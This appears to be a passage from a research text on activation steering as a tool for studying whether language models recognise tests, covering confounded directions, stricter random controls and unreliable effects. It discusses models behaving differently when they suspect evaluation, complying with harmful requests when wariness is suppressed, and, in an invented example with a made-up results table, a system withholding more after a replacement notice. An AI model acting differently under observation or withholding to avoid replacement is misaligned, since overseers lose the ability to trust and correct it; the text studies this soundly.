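The choice of direction matters. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates a model's activations to control whether it refuses requests, reports that random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. Merely disturbing the activations is therefore usually not enough to change whether a model refuses.

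But a direction can combine several concepts, just as a sentence can. Suppose that a prompt's activations are the sum of a part $u$ if the prompt is a test, a part $w$ if it has a benchmark layout, and other parts unrelated to either. If researchers compute the steering direction $v$ as the average difference between tests and ordinary prompts, they get

$$v = u + (s_1 - s_0)\,w,$$

where $s_1$ is the share of tests with a benchmark layout and $s_0$ the share of ordinary prompts with one. In the usual training data, $s_1$ is close to 1 and $s_0$ close to 0, so steering adds the layout along with the test. In a balanced two-by-two design the shares are equal, and only $u$ remains. This is the same bias as in a comparison of texts, only now it is inside the intervention.

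Heidari and colleagues' pairs avoid the layout problem but may have another, because "a real user" and "an AI evaluator" differ in whether the other party is an AI as well as in whether there is a test. Steering towards the evaluator raised a judge's score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering may have made the models believe they were being tested, or only made them more likely to write about evaluation. Similarly, in the experiment with Sonnet 4.5, a model with its representation of suspicious content suppressed might comply with a harmful request because it is less wary, even if it still recognises the test.

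*SteerCheck* (2026) argues that outperforming random directions doesn't show that a direction's effect is specific to a concept. For a stricter control, researchers can build a second direction from the same pairs of texts after randomly swapping the labels within some of them. They can then compare it with the original direction at strengths that change the model's output by the same overall amount, much as Yang and colleagues matched paraphrases to the size of an edit.

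This control can still contain the concept it is supposed to lack. In 25.3% of the paper's random draws, the control direction had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If the random swaps affect clearly fewer than half of the pairs, the differences don't cancel out, and rescaling the result restores much of the original direction. The paper recommends reporting this cosine alongside the effect. Steering towards truthfulness and away from flattery passed the full set of checks in two families of models, so specific effects are possible. In a further test with open-ended answers, a DeepSeek model passed but a Qwen model didn't.

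Steering along the same direction can also have different effects on different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that on some prompts the behaviour changes in the opposite way from the one intended, though this happens less often when the pairs used to build the direction give similar directions. As with edited prompts, opposite changes can therefore be missed if only the average effect is reported. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also affect behaviour well beyond its target, making a model misaligned more generally.

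Strong steering can ruin the model's output. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths, and they excluded these responses from their averages. Even when the text remains fluent, steering may put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. This resembles a failure of overlap, because the result is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in practice.

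Steering and editing are most useful together. Editing the prompt shows whether the replacement notice causes withholding, and steering can help show whether it does so by making the system suspect a test. Suppose the company can access its system's activations and has a direction that suppresses this suspicion. It runs each prompt four ways, with and without the notice and with and without steering.

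| | Withheld without notice | Withheld with notice | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Suspicion suppressed | 6% | 14% | 8 points |

In this invented result, steering makes withholding slightly more common but leaves the effect of the notice unchanged. If the steering did suppress the suspicion, the notice must work in some other way. An effect of only 1 point under steering would be harder to interpret, because the steering might have weakened the effect of everything in the prompt. The company could check this by varying the urgent tone in the same experiment. If urgency still raised withholding as much as before, a general weakening would be a poor explanation.
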